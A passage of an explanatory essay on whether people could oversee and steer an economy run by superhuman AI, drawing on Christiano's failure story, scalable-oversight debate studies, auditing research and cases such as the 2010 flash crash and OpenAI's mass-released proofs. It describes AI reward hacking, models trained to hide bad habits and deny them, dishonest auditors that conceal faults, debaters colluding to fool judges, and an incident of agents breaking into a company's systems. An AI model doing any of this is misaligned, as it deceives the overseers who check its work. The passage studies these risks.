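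Christiano applied this to industry in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, posted soon after Critch's story. In Christiano's version, AI designs new factories and the robots inside them, and AI investors rely on audits produced by AI. Huge solar farms go up, but nobody knows whether the boom is a bubble. Each machine looks for plans that people will approve of once they see the results, so things keep looking good whether or not they are. The story turns out worse than Christiano expects the future to. It assumes that AI is harder to align than he expects, although it also assumes that society handles AI more competently than he expects.

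Pursuing a measured goal can improve things even when the measure is imperfect. Suppose an AI system chooses among thousands of plans using a score that is the sum of real benefit and measurement error. If the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any improvement in the score will be real. People would overestimate their gains but still be better off.

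Pursuing a measured goal can make things worse when it takes resources from something nobody measures. Suppose a plant divides ten units of effort between output, which its owners measure, and safety, which they don't. Suppose also that the plant's real value is output multiplied by safety. An even split gives a value of 25 (5 × 5). If the AI moves four units from safety to output, measured output rises from 5 to 9, but the plant's real value falls from 25 to 9 (9 × 1). The owners could fix this by measuring safety too, if they noticed the problem. Christiano's argument therefore depends on people failing to notice what they have left out, or being unable to measure it.

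*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this scenario is likely enough to worry about, although it doesn't claim that any of its objections is decisive. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman, who also writes about the risks of advanced AI, asked whether AI might tamper with the cameras people used to check on it. Christiano thought people could probably prevent such obvious failures for a long time, because weaker AI systems could catch the early signs. He expected videos of the machines to keep looking fine while the trouble lay in facts too complicated for people to understand.

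Shulman also doubted that a world like this would last. He thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, and that if they had lost the ability to undo it, they would soon lose almost all control. Christiano agreed that the period might be short, perhaps about a year before machines openly took over, but his median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

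Another reader argued that partly aligned AI used to improve alignment might aim at the wrong thing, so people could rely on its solutions only if they could check them. But if they could check work that difficult, supervising AI would already be fairly easy.

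## The case that people could steer an economy they cannot follow in detail

People already depend on an economy that nobody understands in detail. A finance minister doesn't know how to run a smelter or why a factory is short of bolts this week, but her government can still collect taxes, ban poisons and close dangerous plants. The case for human control of an automated economy is that people wouldn't have to follow how the machines did their work either, provided they could decide what the work was for, tell whether it was going well and stop it if it wasn't.

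### Knowledge that no single person has

The American writer Leonard Read argued in *I, Pencil* (1958) that nobody on Earth knew how to make an ordinary pencil. The cedar came from California and Oregon, the graphite from Ceylon, the clay from Mississippi and the pumice in the eraser from Italy. Each material required tools, ships and meals that other people supplied. The head of the pencil company knew only a tiny part of this, and so did the loggers and miners. American factories still made about one and a half billion pencils a year, with nobody in charge of the whole process.

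The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), had already explained how such a process can stay coordinated. Much useful knowledge is about a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for more cargo. It changes constantly, so no central office could collect it all, but prices let people act on it anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, so its users cut back or switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Hayek compared these users to an engineer watching a few dials. Tens of thousands of them adjust in the right direction, though hardly any know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

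Both essays show that production doesn't require anyone to understand all of it. They don't show that people can steer it, and both writers were arguing against central direction. But steering an economy is much easier than planning it. A government that wants less sulphur in the air can issue a fixed number of permits to emit it. Plants that can cut their emissions cheaply will do so, the others will buy permits, and officials don't need to know how any plant made its cuts. Fixed limits like this hold however fast the economy grows, so they partly solve the problems of pace and volume, as long as someone can measure the emissions.

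### When the knowledge belongs to machines

The comparison with today's economy is weaker when machines hold the dispersed knowledge. Read stressed that the loggers and miners who help make a pencil work to buy things they want, not because they want pencils. The system therefore serves people's wants even though nobody designed it to. Machines wouldn't be working to buy things for themselves. In Binder's model of the first years after full automation, consumers end up with only about a tenth of output. Prices would still coordinate production, but that production would mostly serve whoever decided what to build next.

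Human workers also watch the economy while they work in it. A miner who sees a crack in a dam can warn the village below, refuse to keep working or call a newspaper. Someone would have to design that kind of warning into an automated mine. People also make different mistakes from one another, while a million copies of one AI model could all make the same mistake on the same day.

Machines would be easier to supervise than people in one respect. Nobody can copy what a retiring smelter operator knows, but an AI operator could leave a complete record, and inspectors could question an exact copy of the AI. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI undermines Hayek's case against central control by turning local know-how into data that a headquarters can obtain, and by letting the headquarters process far more data than before.

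Their model has a headquarters and *N* similar local sites, each with a manager. Central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by *λ*, but only at the *K* sites whose information headquarters can handle. A manager working alone could get a fraction *α* of the value that the same effort would produce with headquarters' help. Central control is certain to produce more if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

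With 100 sites and an *α* of 0.2, *λ* must exceed 12 if headquarters can handle only ten sites, but only 1.2 if it can handle all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give an early example from the 1980s, when the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could also decentralise knowledge. A restaurant owner with good AI might no longer need a franchise's head office for its knowledge of marketing and supply chains. Whether AI centralises or decentralises the economy affects how people could steer it. A centralised economy would give people one place to inspect and one set of controls, but as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn, central economic power can bring central political power. In a decentralised economy, any single failure would be less serious,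 but inspectors would have many more places to look.

### What people would need in order to steer

Suppose a country asks an AI system to double its electricity supply. Someone has to state the goal fully enough to rule out bad ways of reaching it, perhaps by limiting the land the new plants may cover and the pollution they may cause. People need a few measurements they can trust, such as readings from meters that the AI system doesn't control. They also need the power to halt the work, and someone who can tell when to do so.

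The power to stop is less useful if people are slow to use it. In an economy that doubles every year, a problem that takes one month to notice and two more to halt will have grown by 19 percent in the meantime, which is often tolerable. If noticing and halting take years, people may already depend on the plants they want to close, as they do in Critch's story.

#### Measures that become targets

A measure tends to become less reliable once machines have a reason to score well on it, as in Christiano's story of an economy that looks good by every measure. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training an AI model on mathematics problems and rewarding it when a weaker model judged its answers correct. As training went on, the judge approved more of the answers while fewer were right.

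The researchers could see this because they had correct answers that they had kept out of the training. People steering an economy could do the same by keeping some measures out of the machines' targets and inspecting at random times and places. They could also measure results directly, since it is harder to fake working power in homes in January than a report on the grid's reliability. But some results, such as effects on health, appear too slowly to help much in a fast-growing economy.

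#### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors could check a random sample of plants instead of every plant. If one plant in a hundred had a certain fault, a random sample of 299 would include at least one faulty plant 95 percent of the time. The sample doesn't have to get bigger as the economy grows, so 299 would be enough even for a hundred billion plants. Sampling is therefore a strong answer to the problem of volume when faults are common.

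Sampling fails when a single fault could be catastrophic. The million inspectors in the earlier example could examine only 0.36 percent of the changes made in the eleventh year. That is far more than they would need to estimate how many changes were faulty. But if only one change that year let a plant produce a deadly virus, they would have a 0.36 percent chance of examining it.

#### Ashby's law

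A more general objection comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety, stated in the 1950s, limits what a regulator with few responses can achieve. Suppose a system can suffer *D* different disturbances, the regulator has *R* different responses, and any one response leads to a different result for each disturbance. The regulator then can't reduce the number of possible results below *D*/*R*. With 1,000 disturbances and ten responses, at least 100 results remain possible. An automated economy could go wrong in trillions of ways, and a government has a limited number of responses.

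The law is correct, but its last condition often fails. A fuse can only cut the current, yet it protects a house from every fault that draws too much current. People could likewise respond to many different dangers by shutting a plant down, without working out what had gone wrong, which is a good reason to keep the power to stop. However, this only works if the stopped system is safe, and shutting down a country's whole grid would create a new emergency.

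Ashby's law also applies only to the results that people want to control. They might care about clean water but very little about which valves a chemical plant uses. Where they want finer control, they could add machines that respond on their behalf, as a thermostat does. Those machines could have as many responses as the job required, but people would have to know whether they were working properly.

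### Watching physical growth

Factories are easier to watch than software. Someone can copy a program in seconds and run it with no visible change to the building, but a new steelworks needs land, ore, power lines and months of construction. Heavy industry also uses a lot of energy, which is hard to hide. At the 40 watts per square metre that Binder expects from his thin solar panels, supplying as much energy as the world now uses would take about 450,000 square kilometres of panels, an area roughly the size of Sweden that satellites could easily see.

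Construction time also provides warning of new factories. In an economy that doubled every year, about half of all factories at any moment would be less than a year old, and each would have started as a building site. A government could count these sites and require an inspection before each new plant received power. This would help with the pace and volume of construction, but not with depth. The warning would shrink from months to weeks if AI learned to build factories as fast as Binder's most advanced design assumes.

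Counting factories shows how much industry there is but not what it is for. A plant that makes fertiliser can look much like one that makes explosives. New control software could also change what every robot in the country does, overnight and without any physical change to the factories. Very small machines, if anyone managed to build them, would be much harder to count than steelworks.

### Checking can be easier than making

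People can sometimes check in minutes a solution that took someone else years to find. If most of what superhuman AI produced were that easy to check, people could reject bad designs without being able to invent good ones.

Mathematical proof is the best case. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean, takes a proof written in a formal language and checks every step against fixed rules. The part that does the checking is small enough for experts to examine thoroughly. Once they trust that part, they can accept even a million-line proof without trusting or understanding whoever wrote it. The same method can prove that a control program will never open two particular valves at once. For anything people can state exactly, this solves the problems of pace, volume and depth together, because the checking is automatic and requires no insight.

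The hard part is specifying the problem correctly. A proof about valves relies on a description of the plant, and if that description leaves out a pipe, the plant can explode even though the proof is valid. Nobody has defined a safe town or a good life exactly enough for a machine to prove anything about either.

Checking the long-term effects of a new material can take far longer than inventing it. An AI system might invent a refrigerant in an afternoon, but nobody could be sure for decades what it would do to people or the atmosphere. When chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, they seemed exceptionally safe because they didn't burn and weren't poisonous. In 1974 two other chemists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer. A cleverer investigator might have predicted this sooner from the chemistry, and superhuman AI might predict a great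 deal. But a prediction can only cover the mechanisms someone thought to include, and testing the effects of 30 years of exposure takes 30 years unless there is a reliable way to speed it up.

People could limit the use of a new material until they knew more about it. That would slow growth somewhat, though probably not by much if builders could keep using steel, glass and other familiar materials. The delay would have to be longer for materials that people understood less.

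### AI systems that explain and audit other AI systems

Most industrial designs are harder to check than a formal proof but easier to check than a new refrigerant. Researchers propose using AI systems to help people check such designs when other AI systems produce them. AI auditors could be as fast and as numerous as the AI designers, so they could keep up with the pace and volume of new designs. If they could also explain the designs in terms people understood, they would help with the problem of depth. Scalable oversight is the researchers' term for the general problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor.

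The simplest version is a single AI adviser that explains a design and answers questions, which is how most people already use AI. Its weakness is that people depend on the adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. People judging the answers did worse with one adviser than with two arguing against each other, and the single adviser caused many of their mistakes by obscuring the evidence.

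The alternative is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a proof that, if both debaters argue as well as possible, a judge who can do only a modest amount of work can settle questions that would otherwise require vastly more. For example, a board game that allows 30 moves at each position and lasts 80 moves can be played in about 10¹¹⁸ ways, far too many to examine. But if one debater says that White can force a win and the other denies it, they can play the game out, each choosing the best moves for its side, and the judge has to look only at the final position.

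The proof assumes that the debaters are opponents. If both wanted to deceive the judge, they could agree to argue badly. The proof also assumes that they can break a question into pieces small enough for the judge to check, which may be impossible for a question about a refrigerant.

#### Experiments with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 participants, who answered questions about unfamiliar science and technology. Each question had one true and one false answer. Some participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Others questioned a single adviser, which sometimes defended the false answer. The researchers also tested AI judges less capable than the debaters.

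| Judge | What the judge saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The result for people is encouraging but modest. Guessing would be right half the time, and one person with a debate did only about eight points better than that. The group that saw debates also started with more wrong answers than the group with an adviser, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, there were probably about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, too few to be confident that the final nine-point gap wasn't due to chance.

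Votes worked better than discussion. When people talked the question over after reading a debate, their accuracy hardly changed. In panels made up of copies of one AI model, copies in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The reverse was true in panels of different models. People who rely on AI auditors would therefore have good reason to get them from several developers.

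#### Experiments with AI judges

AI judges matter because people couldn't read a billion debates a year. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had strong models solve programming and logic problems while weaker ones judged the answers. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairs of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just accepting them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critique. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange, so this kind of audit could take little computation. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and all the problems had answers that a computer could verify.

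Kenton and colleagues also added a critic to their experiment with mathematics problems. The critic was the same model in a different role, rewarded more when the judge rejected an answer. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level, whereas without a critic it peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent. But in early trials the critic learned to win by writing very long critiques, which impressed the judge whether or not the answer was wrong. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, and a real fault in a power plant might take more words to explain.

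These experiments used gaps in ability far smaller than the one between people and superhuman AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates that supervision across a larger gap, 400 points on the chess rating scale, would succeed about 52 percent of the time in debate and 9 to 14 percent in three other games. These rates would fall as the supervised system became stronger. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that it is too early to say which supervision method would work best for AI systems that act on their own.

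#### Whether the auditors are honest

All of these methods need at least some AI systems to report what they find. An AI auditor could be dishonest or simply miss things. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how much one auditor missed. They trained 56 models to have a hidden bad habit, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. The auditor then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. Its guesses included the right answer in 35.5 percent of attempts, or 58 percent with the best tool.

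If three auditors each had a 58 percent chance of finding a problem and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only 7 percent of the time. If they had the same blind spots, the second and third would add nothing, and all three would miss it 42 percent of the time. Auditors built from one model, or trained on the same data, would probably tend to fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines the same issue for methods of making AI safe, which also protect people much less if they tend to fail together.

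People could test the auditors as Sheshadri and colleagues did, by planting faults and counting how many the auditors reported. An engineer who couldn't follow the design of a chemical plant might still know how to weaken one of its welds. If auditors found 95 of 100 planted faults, they would probably find most accidental faults of the same kind. The auditors might do worse on faults that no person would think to plant. A dishonest auditor that recognised the tests could also report every planted fault and conceal the rest.

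## Where automated work already outruns the people who check it

In a few fields, machines already work faster than people can check them, and researchers have measured some of the results. These fields offer some evidence of how people might cope with an economy run by superhuman AI, which nobody can yet observe. In share trading, the problem is mainly the machines' speed. In programming and mathematics, it is the amount of work they produce, and in chess and chip design, it is how hard that work is to understand.

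### A crash that took minutes to happen and months to explain

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), a news summary of the official findings, reports that the index ended the day 348 points down.

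Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), concluded that the crash began when an investment firm tried to protect itself against falling prices by selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to an index of American shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm left the sale to a program. Each minute, the program offered 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes.

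That rule works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but much of the trading that afternoon was high-speed programs passing the same contracts back and forth. The more they traded, the faster the firm's program sold. Buyers withdrew, first from the futures and then from individual shares, some of which briefly sold for a cent.

The futures stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. Buyers came back during the pause, and prices began to recover. The safeguard needed no information about why prices were falling, so this is an example of people controlling a system they couldn't follow at the time.

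Explaining the crash took much longer. The regulators' staff published preliminary findings after twelve days, according to CFTC (2010), and the final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), after 147 days. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported that the regulators had concentrated on a single hour, in which about 250 firms traded the futures. An economy that doubled every year would grow by about a third in 147 days.

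The final report left out the possible role of Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house near London. In 2015, American prosecutors accused him of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing such orders, but economists still disagree about how much he affected prices that day.

#### Trading halts since 2010

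The 2010 crash was far too small to halt the whole American share market. The Dow was down about 9 percent at its lowest point, but a halt at that time of day required a fall of 20 percent. Regulators have since lowered the threshold, so a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index now stops all trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes in the last 35 minutes of the day. They have also limited how far a single share can move from its recent average price. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

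The market-wide halt stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. Halts like these give people time to think by pausing automated trading. They can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it hard for traders to work out what some of the funds were worth.

#### Price jumps that last less than a second

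Other crashes end before anyone could press a button. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 sudden large rises and falls in American share prices from 2006 to 2011 that each lasted less than a second and a half. That is more than ten per trading day. They published the study in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), reports that crashes were much more frequent at durations below about 650 milliseconds, and spikes at durations below about 950.

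Johnson and colleagues think that people drop out of the market at those speeds, leaving only machines to trade with each other. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice that her king is under threat. Their explanation is plausible, but their price data didn't identify who was trading. Even the system-wide record of trades can lag at those speeds. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) plots half a second of an otherwise typical day, in which trades on different exchanges reached the record in waves, after varying delays.

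In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) compared these events over several years and found that liquidity, or how easily traders can find someone to buy or sell at close to the current price, plays the main role in causing them. The events also follow a similar pattern from year to year. People therefore have a fair idea of why such crashes happen, but the crashes are too fast for anyone to step in.

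### More code than reviewers can read

At most software companies, a programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it goes into the product. AI has made pull requests much quicker to write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affected reviewing at one company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

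In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in ten months, and by then it labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Lines changed in a typical pull request | 35 | 61 |
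| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests more than tripled, partly because the company had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. These figures imply that people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but that the number no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and nearly all the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

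So far, this doesn't seem to have led to more mistakes. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. Developers who submitted an AI-written change were no more likely to follow it within two weeks with a bug fix in the same project than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures can miss faults nobody has noticed yet, failures in use, and code that will be hard to maintain. Developers may also have given AI the safer changes.

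One explanation is that the AI reviewers caught most of what people used to catch. Another is that the problems caused by weaker review take more than a few months to appear. We can't tell from the records which is right, because they cover what reviewers did but not how well anyone understood the code. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what developers could spend on it. AI accounted for only part of the doubling. According to an estimate by He and colleagues, it raised each developer's output about 1.5-fold.

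#### Whether other programmers review less too

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code projects at 224 organisations. People formally reviewed about 80 percent of changes that showed no sign of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. That gap disappears if each contributor counts equally, so it may come mostly from a few very active users of AI.

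Developers who run fleets of AI agents stand out more. The share of their work that colleagues reviewed fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to less than 30 percent, or to 40 percent in projects that stayed active throughout. Colleagues were already checking less of these developers' work than of other developers' before AI agents were common, and AI seems to have widened that gap.

Studies of open-source software give mixed evidence on how closely people check AI's work. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), people closed most of the changes that a human and an AI had made together without any explicit review. Among these changes, those from outsiders got less scrutiny than those from the project's core members, the opposite of the pattern for purely human work. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes from four of the five AI agents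 studied drew more comments than human changes, even though projects accepted agents' changes slightly faster. People can evidently pay close attention to AI's work when they have a reason to, but many projects don't require it.

People can also fall behind on reading after something has gone wrong. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, investigators had to go through tens of thousands of messages and files.

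### Seven hundred mathematics papers in a day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. An unreleased AI model produced nearly all of the manuscripts. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

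At that rate, one copy of the model could produce 372 results in about 46 days, not counting its failures, and many copies can work at once. If a specialist needed a week to check each result, one specialist would need about eight years to check them all. Several hundred specialists could do it much faster, but only a few people in the world may know a particular problem well, and they have other work.

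OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised another 14. These corrections show that somebody was checking, but not how many of the remaining 719 manuscripts anyone had read closely.

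There seems to be no published count of the manuscripts that independent mathematicians have checked. OpenAI consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, about how to release the work, but the panel didn't endorse the results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs that no computer has verified.

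#### What the machine-checked proofs contributed

About 42 percent of the main results came with a version that the proof assistant Lean can check. Checking those results would otherwise have taken specialists months. Human readers still have to check the rest. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that Lean can't establish whether a result is new or important.

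OpenAI had released a smaller batch of manuscripts two months earlier. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that company staff helped prepare those manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean, and that they take responsibility for their correctness. The October release was more than 70 times as large, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the unverified results might contain errors. Machine checking helped with the volume, but the number of manuscripts grew faster than the number of formal proofs.

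A Lean proof can also be correct without matching the paper it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI released a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. OpenAI says the model took 88 hours to find it and the Lean version took another 17. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not match the paper's argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs.

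The mismatch probably doesn't make the result false, but someone who reads the paper to learn why the checked proof works will find an explanation of something else.

#### Proofs that experts can't read

Some of the manuscripts are also hard to understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it at once as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", according to Infobae, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said the papers he looked at were better at citing other mathematicians.

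An editor or a better model might fix bad writing, which is a different problem from an idea beyond human understanding. A harder case came on 26 October, when OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A committee of five physicists kept the manuscript private for about a month while it examined the claim. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post very critical of OpenAI, says the committee's published assessments mostly check that the Lean code matches the claims made in words. Even if the code is right, that kind of check can't show what physicists might learn from the proof.

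People understood at least one important AI proof soon after it appeared. Mathematicians had long believed that points arranged in a square grid give very nearly the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model found better arrangements. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. They could give a great deal of attention to one result, but it is harder to do that for 372 results.

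### Ideas that people find hard to grasp

#### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, an AI system from DeepMind, learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself and soon played far better than any person. Players studied its games and picked up some of its habits, such as advancing the pawns at the edges of the board. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that people had not noticed and teach them to grandmasters.

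AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that corresponded to a plan, preferring patterns that involved as few numbers as possible. They kept only the patterns that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and that another AI program could learn from examples.

Four grandmasters then each tried puzzles based on three or four of these ideas. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

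| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Second | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Third | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 25 percent of the puzzles before the lessons to 46 percent afterwards. One idea involved moving a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance, which weakened the opponent enough to make giving up the queen worthwhile several moves later. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. But a grandmaster who studied another idea, valuing space above material, found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson and missed the right move in a later one.

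The study is good evidence that people can learn some ideas from a machine that plays much better than they do, but weaker evidence about how many. It tested only four grandmasters, with no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. More importantly, the researchers had already discarded ideas that another program couldn't learn, so the grandmasters may never have seen the ideas that are hardest for people to learn.

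#### Wireless chips with random-looking layouts

Engineers at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras used AI to design parts of wireless chips, including antennas and filters. A neural network predicts how a pattern of metal will affect radio signals, and a search program uses these predictions to compare many patterns. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that the design process takes hours, whereas human designers would need weeks. The engineers made several of the chips, and the chips worked.

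The best layouts look random, and Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". Part of the reason, according to Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, is that human designers build a chip up from components they know, while the AI designs the chip as a single object. If each square in a 17-by-17 grid either has metal or doesn't, there are about 10⁸⁷ possible designs, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

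This is close to the kind of design that an automated economy might favour, with no separate parts for an engineer to examine one by one. Engineers know the physics, so they can still simulate any layout, and they can measure what the finished chip does. But they don't have a short explanation of why this layout beats the others. That matters little for a filter they can test thoroughly, though it would matter more for a machine that might behave differently in untested conditions.

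Princeton University (2025) says the group's AI-assisted designs often defy intuition but outperform conventional chips. Sengupta told SciTechDaily, however, that the AI's designs have pitfalls that human designers still need to correct.

### When a delay becomes a lasting loss

All these machines do narrow jobs in an economy that people still run. An exchange can close for the night, a software company can hire more reviewers, and nobody has to build anything on an unchecked theorem. People also later understood several of the cases. The examples therefore show that checking can fall behind automated work, but they don't show that the gap has to last.

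Understanding changes later is less reassuring in an economy that grows quickly, because most of what exists is new. Suppose the number of changes grows as fast as the economy and people understand every change after the same delay. The table shows what share of all changes so far they would not yet understand.

| Delay before people understand a change | Economy doubling every 23 years | Economy doubling every year |
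|---|---|---|
| 12 days, as for the preliminary report on the 2010 crash | 0.1% | 2% |
| 147 days, as for the final report | 1% | 24% |
| Six years, roughly the time from AlphaZero to the lessons for grandmasters | 17% | 98% |

The examples only indicate the range of delays, since investigating a crash may take more or less time than investigating a power plant. Many changes would also be copies of familiar designs. Still, in an economy that doubled every year, a six-year delay that people can tolerate today would leave them understanding almost nothing recent, even if they could eventually understand every idea.

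That would still be a backlog, which people could work through if they paused the changes. The loss would be lasting if more time didn't help. One sign would be a growing number of serious failures that capable investigators couldn't explain after years of work, even with complete records. A single unexplained failure wouldn't be enough, because some accidents have always gone unexplained.

Testing people directly would give better evidence. Each year, an inspector could pick changes at random and ask the people responsible to predict what would happen if, say, a pump failed or demand doubled. The inspector could then compare their answers with a real test or a trusted simulation. A sample of about 400 changes would be enough to estimate the share that people understood, with a margin of error of five percentage points. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes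 regular audits of understanding for AI research, where the same problem may appear early.

Researchers should test people both with and without AI. If people did well only with an AI's help, their understanding would depend on the AI being honest and available. If scores without AI fell year after year, and training no longer raised them, that would be strong evidence of a lasting loss of understanding. None of the studies of trading, programming or mathematics includes a test like this. The chess study does test people before and after a lesson, and their scores went up.

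People could also lose expertise because they stop learning, even when nothing is too hard for them. The mathematician Daniel Litt told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he sees some chance that human expertise in mathematics will disappear completely. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medalist, worries that mathematicians will lose direct experience of understanding, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). These are predictions, and mathematics departments still have many people who can find a wrong sign in a proof. Testing each year's new doctoral graduates on similar flawed proofs, without AI, would show whether that ability was changing.

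## Whether the growth could be held back, and the dangers if it is not

When machines work faster than people can check them, the simplest remedy is to slow the machines down. A government that wanted time to understand its new power plants could stop approving more until its engineers caught up. Whether it would dare might depend on what other governments were doing.

### The pressure to keep up

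Binder thinks regulation would slow an automated economy, but that stopping one entirely would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, he argues, builders would move to a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. If the whole United States refused and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both refused, they would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. The temptation would last, because any country that gave in would be vastly richer within a few years, and Binder concludes that some country would.

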